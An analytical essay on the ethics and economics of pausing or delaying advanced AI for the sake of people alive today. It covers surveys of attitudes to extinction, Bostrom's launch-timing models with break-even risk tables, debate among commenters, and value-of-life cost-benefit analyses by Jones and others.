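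Timmerman thinks most people's work similarly benefits people who are already alive. Those who do lose their life's work could find something else worth doing. The cancer researcher, for instance, could fight global poverty and might do more good that way. People could also stop making sacrifices for later generations, such as saving water or planning cities for future residents. Timmerman thinks it would still be right to mourn the loss of humanity's future, even if it made nobody's own life worse. In *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* (2017), J. D. Gray likewise argues that Scheffler's scenarios might leave much of life's value and meaning intact.

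Timmerman's argument assumes that society keeps working and that most people have many years left when they hear the news, and an AI catastrophe might not meet these conditions. Someone with twelve years left might retrain and start again, which would hardly be possible in two. If Timmerman is right about how people can adapt, a postponement is worth more when the catastrophe would otherwise be very close.

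Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely humanity was to die out within the next century or so. The median answer was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one. If these answers reflect what people really expect, which they may not, many people already believe there is a substantial risk of extinction and live without the general despair of James's novel. This is some indirect evidence that a risk of this size doesn't make life lose its value, although Scheffler's claim is about an end that is certain.

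### Surveys on the badness of extinction

Person-affecting views would have little practical importance if almost everyone cared mainly about humanity's distant future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people do, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

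If only the immediate deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large as the second. Judging the second to be larger means treating extinction as uniquely bad, since only extinction takes away humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to answer one of five versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
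|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

In the plain version, about four in five people thought that the first 80% of deaths made a bigger difference than the last 20%, which would also end humanity's future. For these people, losing that future was less bad than the deaths of a further 60% of the population, roughly the difference between the two death tolls. Postponing the catastrophe would let people alive today keep more of their lives, which would protect much of what these respondents seem to care about.

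But their answers depended on how the scenario was described. Adding a few sentences about the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and promising a utopia more than tripled it. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people neglect the future when nobody mentions it, so answers to the plain version may not show what they would think after reflection. The sterilisation version, in which nobody dies early, is close to Scheffler's infertility case. It clearly raised the share in Britain, but the increase in the United States was not statistically significant.

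Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77% in the utopian one. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%. People who work on these risks may therefore value a postponement differently than the public does.

In a separate American sample of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), close to the midpoint of 4. This roughly fits Broome's intuition of neutrality, though strong disagreement could also produce an average near the middle.

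Coleman and colleagues found that 69% and 66% of their two American samples, and 70% of their Chinese sample, thought human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. When American respondents ranked eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American respondent thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's top priority.

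The reasons that participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who die. So these results do not mean that people care only about the living. People's priorities were also hard to change. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked extinction no higher against other problems. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning also left priorities unchanged.

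Coleman and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this. One is that some people may believe that extinction is inevitable and that lowering the risk for a while would not change the long-term outlook. Neither survey tested whether people think this way. To test it directly, researchers could tell participants that humanity will certainly go extinct and ask how much they would give up for that to happen in sixty years instead of ten.

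## What is lost when AI's benefits are delayed as well

Barnett points out that delaying AI also delays its cures, and the life-years counted so far don't include this loss. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI would soon make those deaths avoidable, the people who die during a pause lose far more life than the pause adds to anyone else's. Caring only about existing people can therefore lead someone to oppose delay or to support it.

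### The operation and its prize

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery instead of Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have used. A heart patient who refuses surgery still dies of the disease, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safe.

In the model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. Bostrom calls this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill people in their twenties.

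Suppose the only choice is between launching today and never launching, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. For example, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

The threshold depends heavily on how much people would gain from successful AI. If it gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33%. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, the threshold would be 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60.

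### A delay that does nothing for safety

Bostrom is mainly interested in delays that give safety research time to work. A pure delay appears only in the "no progress" row of his tables, where the advice is to launch immediately at every listed risk up to 95% and never to launch at 99%.

Let L0 be life expectancy without superintelligence, L1 life expectancy after a successful launch, and p the risk at launch. Someone who lives to see the launch can expect (1 − p) × L1 more years. Each year of delay adds a year of ordinary life, but it also carries a 1/L0 chance of dying before the launch and missing the prize. So, for a short delay:

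change in life expectancy per year of delay = 1 − (1 − p) × L1/L0

This is positive only if p is above 1 − L0/L1, which is the break-even risk.

| | If successful AI brings 1,400 years | If successful AI brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even risk | 97% | 33% |
| A year's delay at 4% risk | −32.6 life-years | −0.44 |
| A year's delay at 20% risk | −27 | −0.2 |
| A year's delay at 50% risk | −16.5 | +0.25 |
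| A year's delay at 100% risk | +1 | +1 |

At a 50% risk and with the larger prize, reaching the launch is worth 700 expected years. At the start of a delay, the net loss is 16.5 expected years per year of delay, because a 2.5% annual chance of dying before the launch subtracts 17.5 and the extra year of ordinary life adds one. Over a full year the net loss is 16.3, because the number of people still waiting shrinks. The bottom row is the asteroid case, which has no prize.

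A pure delay breaks even at the same level of risk as never launching. A pure delay of t years changes life expectancy by (L0 − (1 − p) × L1) × (1 − e^(−t/L0)). The second factor is always positive and grows with t, so the first factor determines whether delay helps. If one year of pure delay raises life expectancy, two years raise it more, and never launching raises it most. A person-affecting case for a short pause followed by a launch therefore has to rely on something else, such as safety progress.

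Under the formula, Greenblatt's guess of 5% to 20% for indefinite delay in the LessWrong exchange matches the break-even risk if successful AI gives the average person only about 2 to 10 more years. At Barnett's 4% risk, a pure delay is a loss if success adds more than about 1.7 years, so someone who puts the risk that low and expects even modest medical gains from AI has good reason to oppose a pure delay.

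### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk today is p0, the risk after t years is p0·e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. (A fall of 5% a year means r = −ln 0.95, or about 0.051.) With m0 for the annual death rate before the launch, here 1/40, and m1 for the rate afterwards, here 1/1,400, life expectancy for a launch at time t is:

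E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch, t*, is in about 8.8 years, when the risk has fallen to about 32%. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774. Waiting longer would make the launch safer still, but not by enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

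The table shows the best waits for other combinations.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
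| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. If safety research works fast, it removes most of the risk within a couple of years, and if it hardly works at all, there is little reason to wait for it. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 31.4 years. His table has 14.3, which looks like a misprint.

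The risk at the best launch date is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), which does not depend on the starting risk. If the starting risk is higher, the best launch date is later, when the risk has fallen to the same 32%.

These results assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but the real rate for the near future is about 0.7%. The difference matters much more here than for a ten-year postponement, because each person who dies early now loses a chance at 1,400 years of life. With a realistic death rate, a year of pure delay at 50% risk takes away about 4 life-years per person instead of 16.5.

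The best launch date also moves later if the death rate rises as people age. Suppose 0.72% of today's population die in the first year and the rate then climbs by 4% a year, which still leaves the average person just under 40 years to live. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 17 years, roughly twice as long as before, and the risk at launch is about 21%. The 97% threshold hardly changes, since it depends only on average lifespans. But the argument for launching within a few years is much weaker than it appears from the tables.

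*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is an earlier model with the same structure as Bostrom's, but it counts the survival of civilisation instead of individuals. Waiting exposes humanity to a constant background risk of extinction from other causes, while the risk of deploying superintelligence falls exponentially. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk reaches about 1%. In Bostrom's model, with the same rate of safety progress, it is when the risk reaches about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is nearly 40 years in Binder's model and 9 in Bostrom's. Almost all of the difference comes from replacing a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out with a 2.5% yearly chance that any given person dies.

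### Better lives, diminishing returns and late progress

The later versions of Bostrom's model discount future years by 3% a year. If AI's only benefit is a longer life, discounting by itself makes waiting more attractive. When the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also assumed to be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

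Raising the quality of life after the launch further has less and less effect on the best launch date. Once that quality is high enough, ordinary life before the launch hardly matters, and the best date is the one that gives people the greatest chance of surviving to enjoy life afterwards. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would be worthwhile in this example whenever the risk was above about 34%.

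Most people probably don't think that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by valuing *x* more years of life in proportion to *x* to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value longer lives. In the simple choice between now and never, without discounting, this lowers the 97% threshold to about 93% and the 33% threshold to about 26%. In the timing example, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

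Diminishing returns also give a pure delay some value below the break-even risk. If AI kills everyone, launching today leaves people with no future years, and the first years added to zero are the most valuable. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about 1.7 years, although his table lists immediate launch. (The next row, where the risk falls by 0.1% a year, lists a wait of 1.9 years.) This result deserves little weight because it depends on counting only future years, so that a 50-year-old killed today has a total of zero. The effect would disappear if the years people had already lived also counted.

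The assumption of steady safety progress may matter more. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his illustrative scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

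In one scenario, such a system is five years away, and the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, to about 39% when the system is ready. A pause of 1.3 years then lowers the risk to about 20%, which would have taken more than twelve years at the earlier pace. A 1.3-year pause is the best choice in this scenario because progress slows sharply afterwards.

In the model, a government that could also choose how soon the system was ready would do best to skip the five years of slow progress and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the expected burst of progress didn't come, or competition made the pause impossible, hurrying would have given up five years of research. Bostrom himself lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

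Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. Bostrom adds a version in which nobody knows the risk at first, and the system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In the scenario with five years of slow progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years and slightly raises the risk.

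### Who gains from waiting

An average of 40 years left to live hides a conflict between people who have much less time and people who have much more. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, then in the constant-death-rate model someone with ten years left does best if the launch happens now, while someone with sixty years left does best if it happens in about 15 years.

The true gap is wider, because young people face most of their risk of death in old age. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that successful AI is supposed to give everyone. For that person, launching AI is much more dangerous than waiting the first few decades, which adds almost no risk.

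Illness, like old age, leaves people with fewer expected years of life and so favors an earlier launch. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so the poor and the miserable should prefer earlier dates too. This holds even though poor countries have younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The gap in life expectancy outweighs the gap in age.

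Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. On this prioritarian view, the interests of the old, ill and poor get extra weight, which brings the best launch date forward. How far depends on whether being worse off means having few years left, which favors the old, or having lived few years so far, which favors the young. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has the better claim to it.

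The "full cup" view would change the answer much more. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living far beyond seventy adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before turning seventy. Successful AI can then add at most four years that count, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 10%. If AI would also make all 40 years twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 55%.

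Bostrom thinks people find the full cup view attractive because old age now so often means pain, isolation and failing health, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for several more centuries of their own.

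In the simple version of the model, the recommended wait gets exactly one year shorter with each year that passes, because the risk falls in the meantime. A government consulting the model every year would therefore not keep finding that it should wait another three years, as a commenter on the paper worried it would. But Bostrom raises a similar problem. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, each new group may prefer to wait a few decades, and the launch may never come.

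### Objections to the trade

The sharpest objection is to what the 97% threshold would permit. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter replied that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this abhorrent, but the original gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations, because if it fails, nobody is left to have children.

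Bostrom answered that the threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people may be different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The first answer limits what the threshold means, but the commenter pointed out that the fuller models also recommend launches at high risk, such as the 32% in the example above. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is less convincing for a launch, because somebody has to decide to launch. The two cases do differ in how unequal the outcomes are, though it is odd to prefer a gamble because everyone would die together.

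Other objections are about what existing people want. Jan Kulveit argued that a count of life-years leaves out some of their preferences, including that their children live well and that the world doesn't end. Bostrom replies that the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. That seems fair for relations between living people, but the wish for humanity to survive isn't offset in this way, because only a failed launch threatens it.

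Oliver Habryka pressed this point in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He compared its stance to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death, and argued that existing people do care about humanity's future. Governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may exist one day, so concern for existing people describes their behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh the two equally, but objected that the paper gives the future no weight at all.

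Giving even a small weight to future generations can change the results. One commenter reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, this would extend the acceptable wait from 8.8 years to almost 22 and halve the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%. Launching somewhat later than the date that maximizes life expectancy reduces it only slightly.

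Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks for a thousand years of life. His main objection is that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any policy, and that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. This does not answer Haggstrom's main objection. A calculation that a gamble is good for the average person does not give anyone the right to take it on everybody's behalf, particularly when the young and the old have opposite interests in its timing.

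Some commenters also questioned whether everyone would get the longer life, since the people who controlled the AI might keep its benefits for themselves or treat everyone else cruelly. The break-even formula can account for benefits being withheld if L1 is an average over the possible outcomes. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing, L1 is 176 years and the break-even risk is still 77%. The chance would have to be below 1% to bring the break-even risk down to 20%. Cruelty is harder to dismiss, because a long life that is worse than death makes L1 negative in that outcome, and the technology that prolongs lives would also prolong the suffering.

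Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised life expectancy to 400 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 71%. Bostrom says that such a breakthrough, or even the firm prospect of one, could justify a much longer wait. When he assumes that death rates fall to 1/1,400 as soon as a system is ready to launch, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research would be a good way to reduce what is lost by waiting, but that progress so far has been slow. The potential for medical progress is also a reason to exempt medical AI from a pause, if regulators can distinguish it from dangerous AI.

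### How much risk a year's delay must remove

Under KatjaGrace's essay, Greenblatt, Barnett and Habryka discussed a simpler form of the trade-off, asking how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. In the constant-death-rate model, the required reduction is m0 × (1 − p) − m1, which is 2.3 percentage points if the risk is 5% and 1.2 if it is 50%. With the real death rate of about 0.7%, the required reductions for the coming year are 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points.

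Greenblatt's own threshold was about 0.1 percentage points. He is mostly concerned with the long-term future, and would lower the threshold to 0.002 if deaths during the delay were the only harm it caused. He set it higher because of the chance, which he put at around 1% a year, that a war, a pandemic or some other shock leaves AI under less careful control. He guessed that the common-sense threshold would also be nearer 0.1 than 1, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age.

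Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1 percentage point. He based this on how people behave, since they spend heavily on health care and medical research and very little on preventing extinction, while governments run up debts and birth rates fall. Greenblatt objected that people also spend little on research into ageing. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine, from heart drugs to anti-smoking campaigns, in effect fights ageing, and Greenblatt was partly persuaded. Habryka thought even 0.1 percentage points was far too high if it meant accepting that much extra risk just to have AI's benefits a year earlier, and guessed that society would accept about 0.01.

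These thresholds lead to very different waits. The table applies them to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

| Risk that a year's delay must remove | Who proposed it | Wait before launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percentage points | Bostrom's model, at its best launch date | 9 years | 32% |
| 1 | Barnett, for common sense | 18 years | 20% |
| 0.1 | Greenblatt, all things considered | 63 years | 2% |
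| 0.01 | Habryka, for society | 108 years | 0.2% |

Greenblatt has elsewhere estimated that a person-affecting view would also support a threshold of about 1 percentage point, if extra years of life count for much less after the first 500. So someone who is concerned for existing people and accepts Bostrom's hopes for medicine could still favor later dates than he does.

Over a pause of a few years, though, the thresholds may matter less than how much the pause reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and a five-year pause halves it, as Greenblatt thinks a well-timed one could, the risk falls by 2 percentage points per year of delay. That is roughly break-even in Bostrom's model and far above the other thresholds. If the risk is only 4%, as Barnett believes, halving it removes 0.4 points a year, which meets Greenblatt's threshold but not Barnett's. If Barnett is also right to doubt that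 a pause would reduce the risk this much, it would do little more than postpone both the catastrophe and AI's benefits.

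## What a delay is worth in public cost-benefit analysis

A government evaluating a pause would probably use cost-benefit analysis, as its agencies already do for road safety and air pollution. These agencies put a price on lives, give less weight to later benefits, and count mainly the country's own citizens. This approach is close to a combination of a person-affecting view and a near-term one.

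### The price of an extra year

Agencies price the prevention of a death using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate such amounts by asking people, or by looking at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

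In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) divides $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. If everyone would otherwise die today, a one-year postponement gives the average person slightly less than one more year, so it is worth about $250,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $85 trillion, compared with annual US GDP of about $31 trillion, according to Gilson's (2026) article on Jones's work.

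If the catastrophe is ten years away, the extra year is worth less today because some people will not live long enough to benefit from it. Shulman and Thornley project that about 6.5% of Americans will die of other causes in the next decade. Discounting lowers the value further.

| Catastrophe moved | Discount rate | Value per American | Value for the US | In years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From today to year one | none needed | $250,000 | $85 trillion | 2.7 |
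| From year ten to year eleven | 0% | $234,000 | $80 trillion | 2.6 |
| From year ten to year eleven | 3% | $174,000 | $59 trillion | 1.9 |
| From year ten to year eleven | 7% | $119,000 | $40 trillion | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the catastrophe is certain and leave out any benefits of AI that the delay would postpone. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in year ten, the 3% figure falls to about $590 billion, or 2% of a year's GDP.

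The dollar value of a life-year is uncertain. American health analysts often use $50,000 for a quality-adjusted life-year, which Shulman and Thornley say would be over $100,000 if updated for inflation and growth. At $100,000, every value in the table falls by 60%. But dividing $10 million evenly over 40 years assumes that people value their later years as much as the next one. If they discount their own future at 3%, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 for a year lived soon.

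### From small risks to the death of everyone

Few people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk, and it cannot be used to work out how much of its income a country should give up to avoid certain extinction. The $85 trillion is useful mainly for comparison with other life-saving policies that agencies value at the same price per life. The $590 billion is easier to take literally, since a 1% risk is nearer to the risks that people pay to avoid.

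In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on a later paper by Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that his method has to assume that the death of everyone is only as bad as all the individual deaths added together. She compares this with what the United States spends on asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. At a tenth of the usual value per life, postponing an immediate catastrophe by a year would still be worth more than a quarter of US GDP.

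Chevalier suggests that spending is low either because people really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or because they find it hard to judge very small risks. She also notes that one country's asteroid defence protects every other country, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The first explanation seems the least likely, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. Legislators' funding decisions are weak evidence of what people would pay to go on living.

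Lashkari likewise asks, in the conference slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. For a government that counts only its living citizens, the two are nearly the same, so adding up individual lives is a reasonable method, though it leaves out whatever people would pay for humanity to outlast them.

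### Discounting and the break-even risk

American agencies mostly discount at between 2% and 7% a year, partly because people prefer benefits sooner and partly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere. At a discount rate of d, a year of life t years from now counts for e^(−dt) of a year today. With a constant death rate of m0, the chance of living to see it is e^(−m0·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future time gives 1/(m0 + d), so discounting has the same effect as an extra cause of death. Life after a successful launch, with a death rate of m1, is worth 1/(m1 + d) discounted years. If p is the risk at launch, then for a short pure delay:

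change in discounted life-years per year of delay = 1 − (1 − p) × (m0 + d)/(m1 + d)

The delay breaks even when this is zero, which gives:

break-even risk = 1 − (m1 + d)/(m0 + d)

The table uses Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it.

| Discount rate | Ordinary life, in discounted years | Life after successful AI | Break-even risk | If life after AI is twice as good |
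|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 28.6 | 93.3 | 69% | 85% |
| 2% | 22.2 | 48.3 | 54% | 77% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 72% |
| 7% | 10.5 | 14.1 | 26% | 63% |

At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Most of the 1,400 years are too far away to matter much, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away, keep much of their weight. Successful AI is then worth less than twice an ordinary life instead of 35 times as much.

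Realistic death rates lower the threshold further. Few people would die during a year's delay and miss the launch, so the main loss is that everyone else gets its benefits a year later. If the death rate starts low and rises with age, as in the earlier timing example, a short delay is worthwhile at a 3% discount rate if the risk is above about 17%. Never launching is better than launching today only if the risk is above about 35%. At a 30% risk, the best choice is to wait about 16 years and then launch, even if AI gets no safer in the meantime. With a constant death rate, the two thresholds are the same, so waiting and then launching is never the best choice.

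In Bostrom's timing model, discounting favours a later launch when life afterwards is no better than life now. It can favour an earlier launch if AI makes life much better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the improvement and an impatient person minds that more. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and a life that becomes twice as good, a 3% discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7.

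If r is the rate of safety progress, the switch happens when life after the launch is more than 1 + (m0 − m1)/r times as good as life now, which is only 1.23 times in this example. For a pure delay, r is zero, so no improvement is large enough to cause the switch. Discounting then always lowers the break-even risk, although a better life after AI raises it.

Rates designed for money may also be too high for life-years. Studies that Lashkari cites suggest that when income rises by 1%, the value of life rises by 0.5% to 1%. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a government that discounts money at 3% should therefore discount life-years at 1% to 2%. The break-even risk would then be between 54% and 69%.

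*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and uses a discount rate of zero in its main results, arguing that ordinary rates make people neglect human survival. A zero rate supports caution when future generations count, but if only living people count, it makes the case for a pure delay much weaker, because the 1,400 years are then valued in full.

### Jones on growth, longer lives and risk

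Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries some risk of extinction, and the society chooses in advance how long to run it. Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk come at once and that consumption stays constant afterward.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk of catastrophe. Jones puts annual consumption in the United States today at around $40,000 per person, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about six years of consumption. If growth is 10% and the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and the society should never switch AI on. If the risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year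 of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How long people should run AI depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The best run then lasts 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, welfare has a ceiling, and the average American is already at six-sevenths of it. The best run lasts 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, it lasts 2.4 years and carries a 2% risk.

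In this model, poorer people should accept more risk because they gain more from growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. They would accept the 2% annual risk that the average American should refuse.

The same utility function gives a rough idea of how much people could pay for a postponement. Suppose everyone will die in ten years but could buy an eleventh year by consuming less in all eleven years. With γ = 2, and ignoring discounting and other deaths, they would give up at most 35% of their consumption. That adds up to 3.9 years of consumption, compared with six at the usual price of a life-year. If everyone would otherwise die today, they would give up at most 86% of one year's consumption for one more year.

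Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at launch, and the choice is between launching now and never launching. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model counts people born later but discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
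|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%. According to Jones, this is because longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gains from longer lives do not shrink as people get richer. With a 1% discount rate and a death rate that falls from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even formula gives almost the same answer, 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. If AI instead cut the death rate to Bostrom's 0.07%, the acceptable risk would be 46%.

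The cautious results for AI that brings only wealth depend on γ being well above 1, which Lashkari questions in a set of slides. If the value of life rises no faster than income, γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. At γ = 2, a 1% rise in income would raise the value of life by about 2.2%. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. The income studies provide little evidence about welfare at 55 times today's consumption, so they do not settle the value of γ. The effect of longer lives is more reliable because it hardly changes between γ = 2 and γ = 3.

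Tom Houlden (2024) extends the first model in a paper also titled *The AI Dilemma*. Houlden lets the risk arrive over time and assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI. These changes make AI less attractive, and in one case the best period for running it falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then adds a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future.

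The higher, more cautious values of γ do not favour the pause because a society with a high γ would run AI only briefly, so it would take little risk anyway and gain less from safer AI. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but according to a 2025 correction, the code had missed some cases where pausing was worthwhile. The six-month results are also an incomplete guide to AI policy, since they include lost growth but not deaths from diseases that AI might have cured.

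### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than GDP per person.

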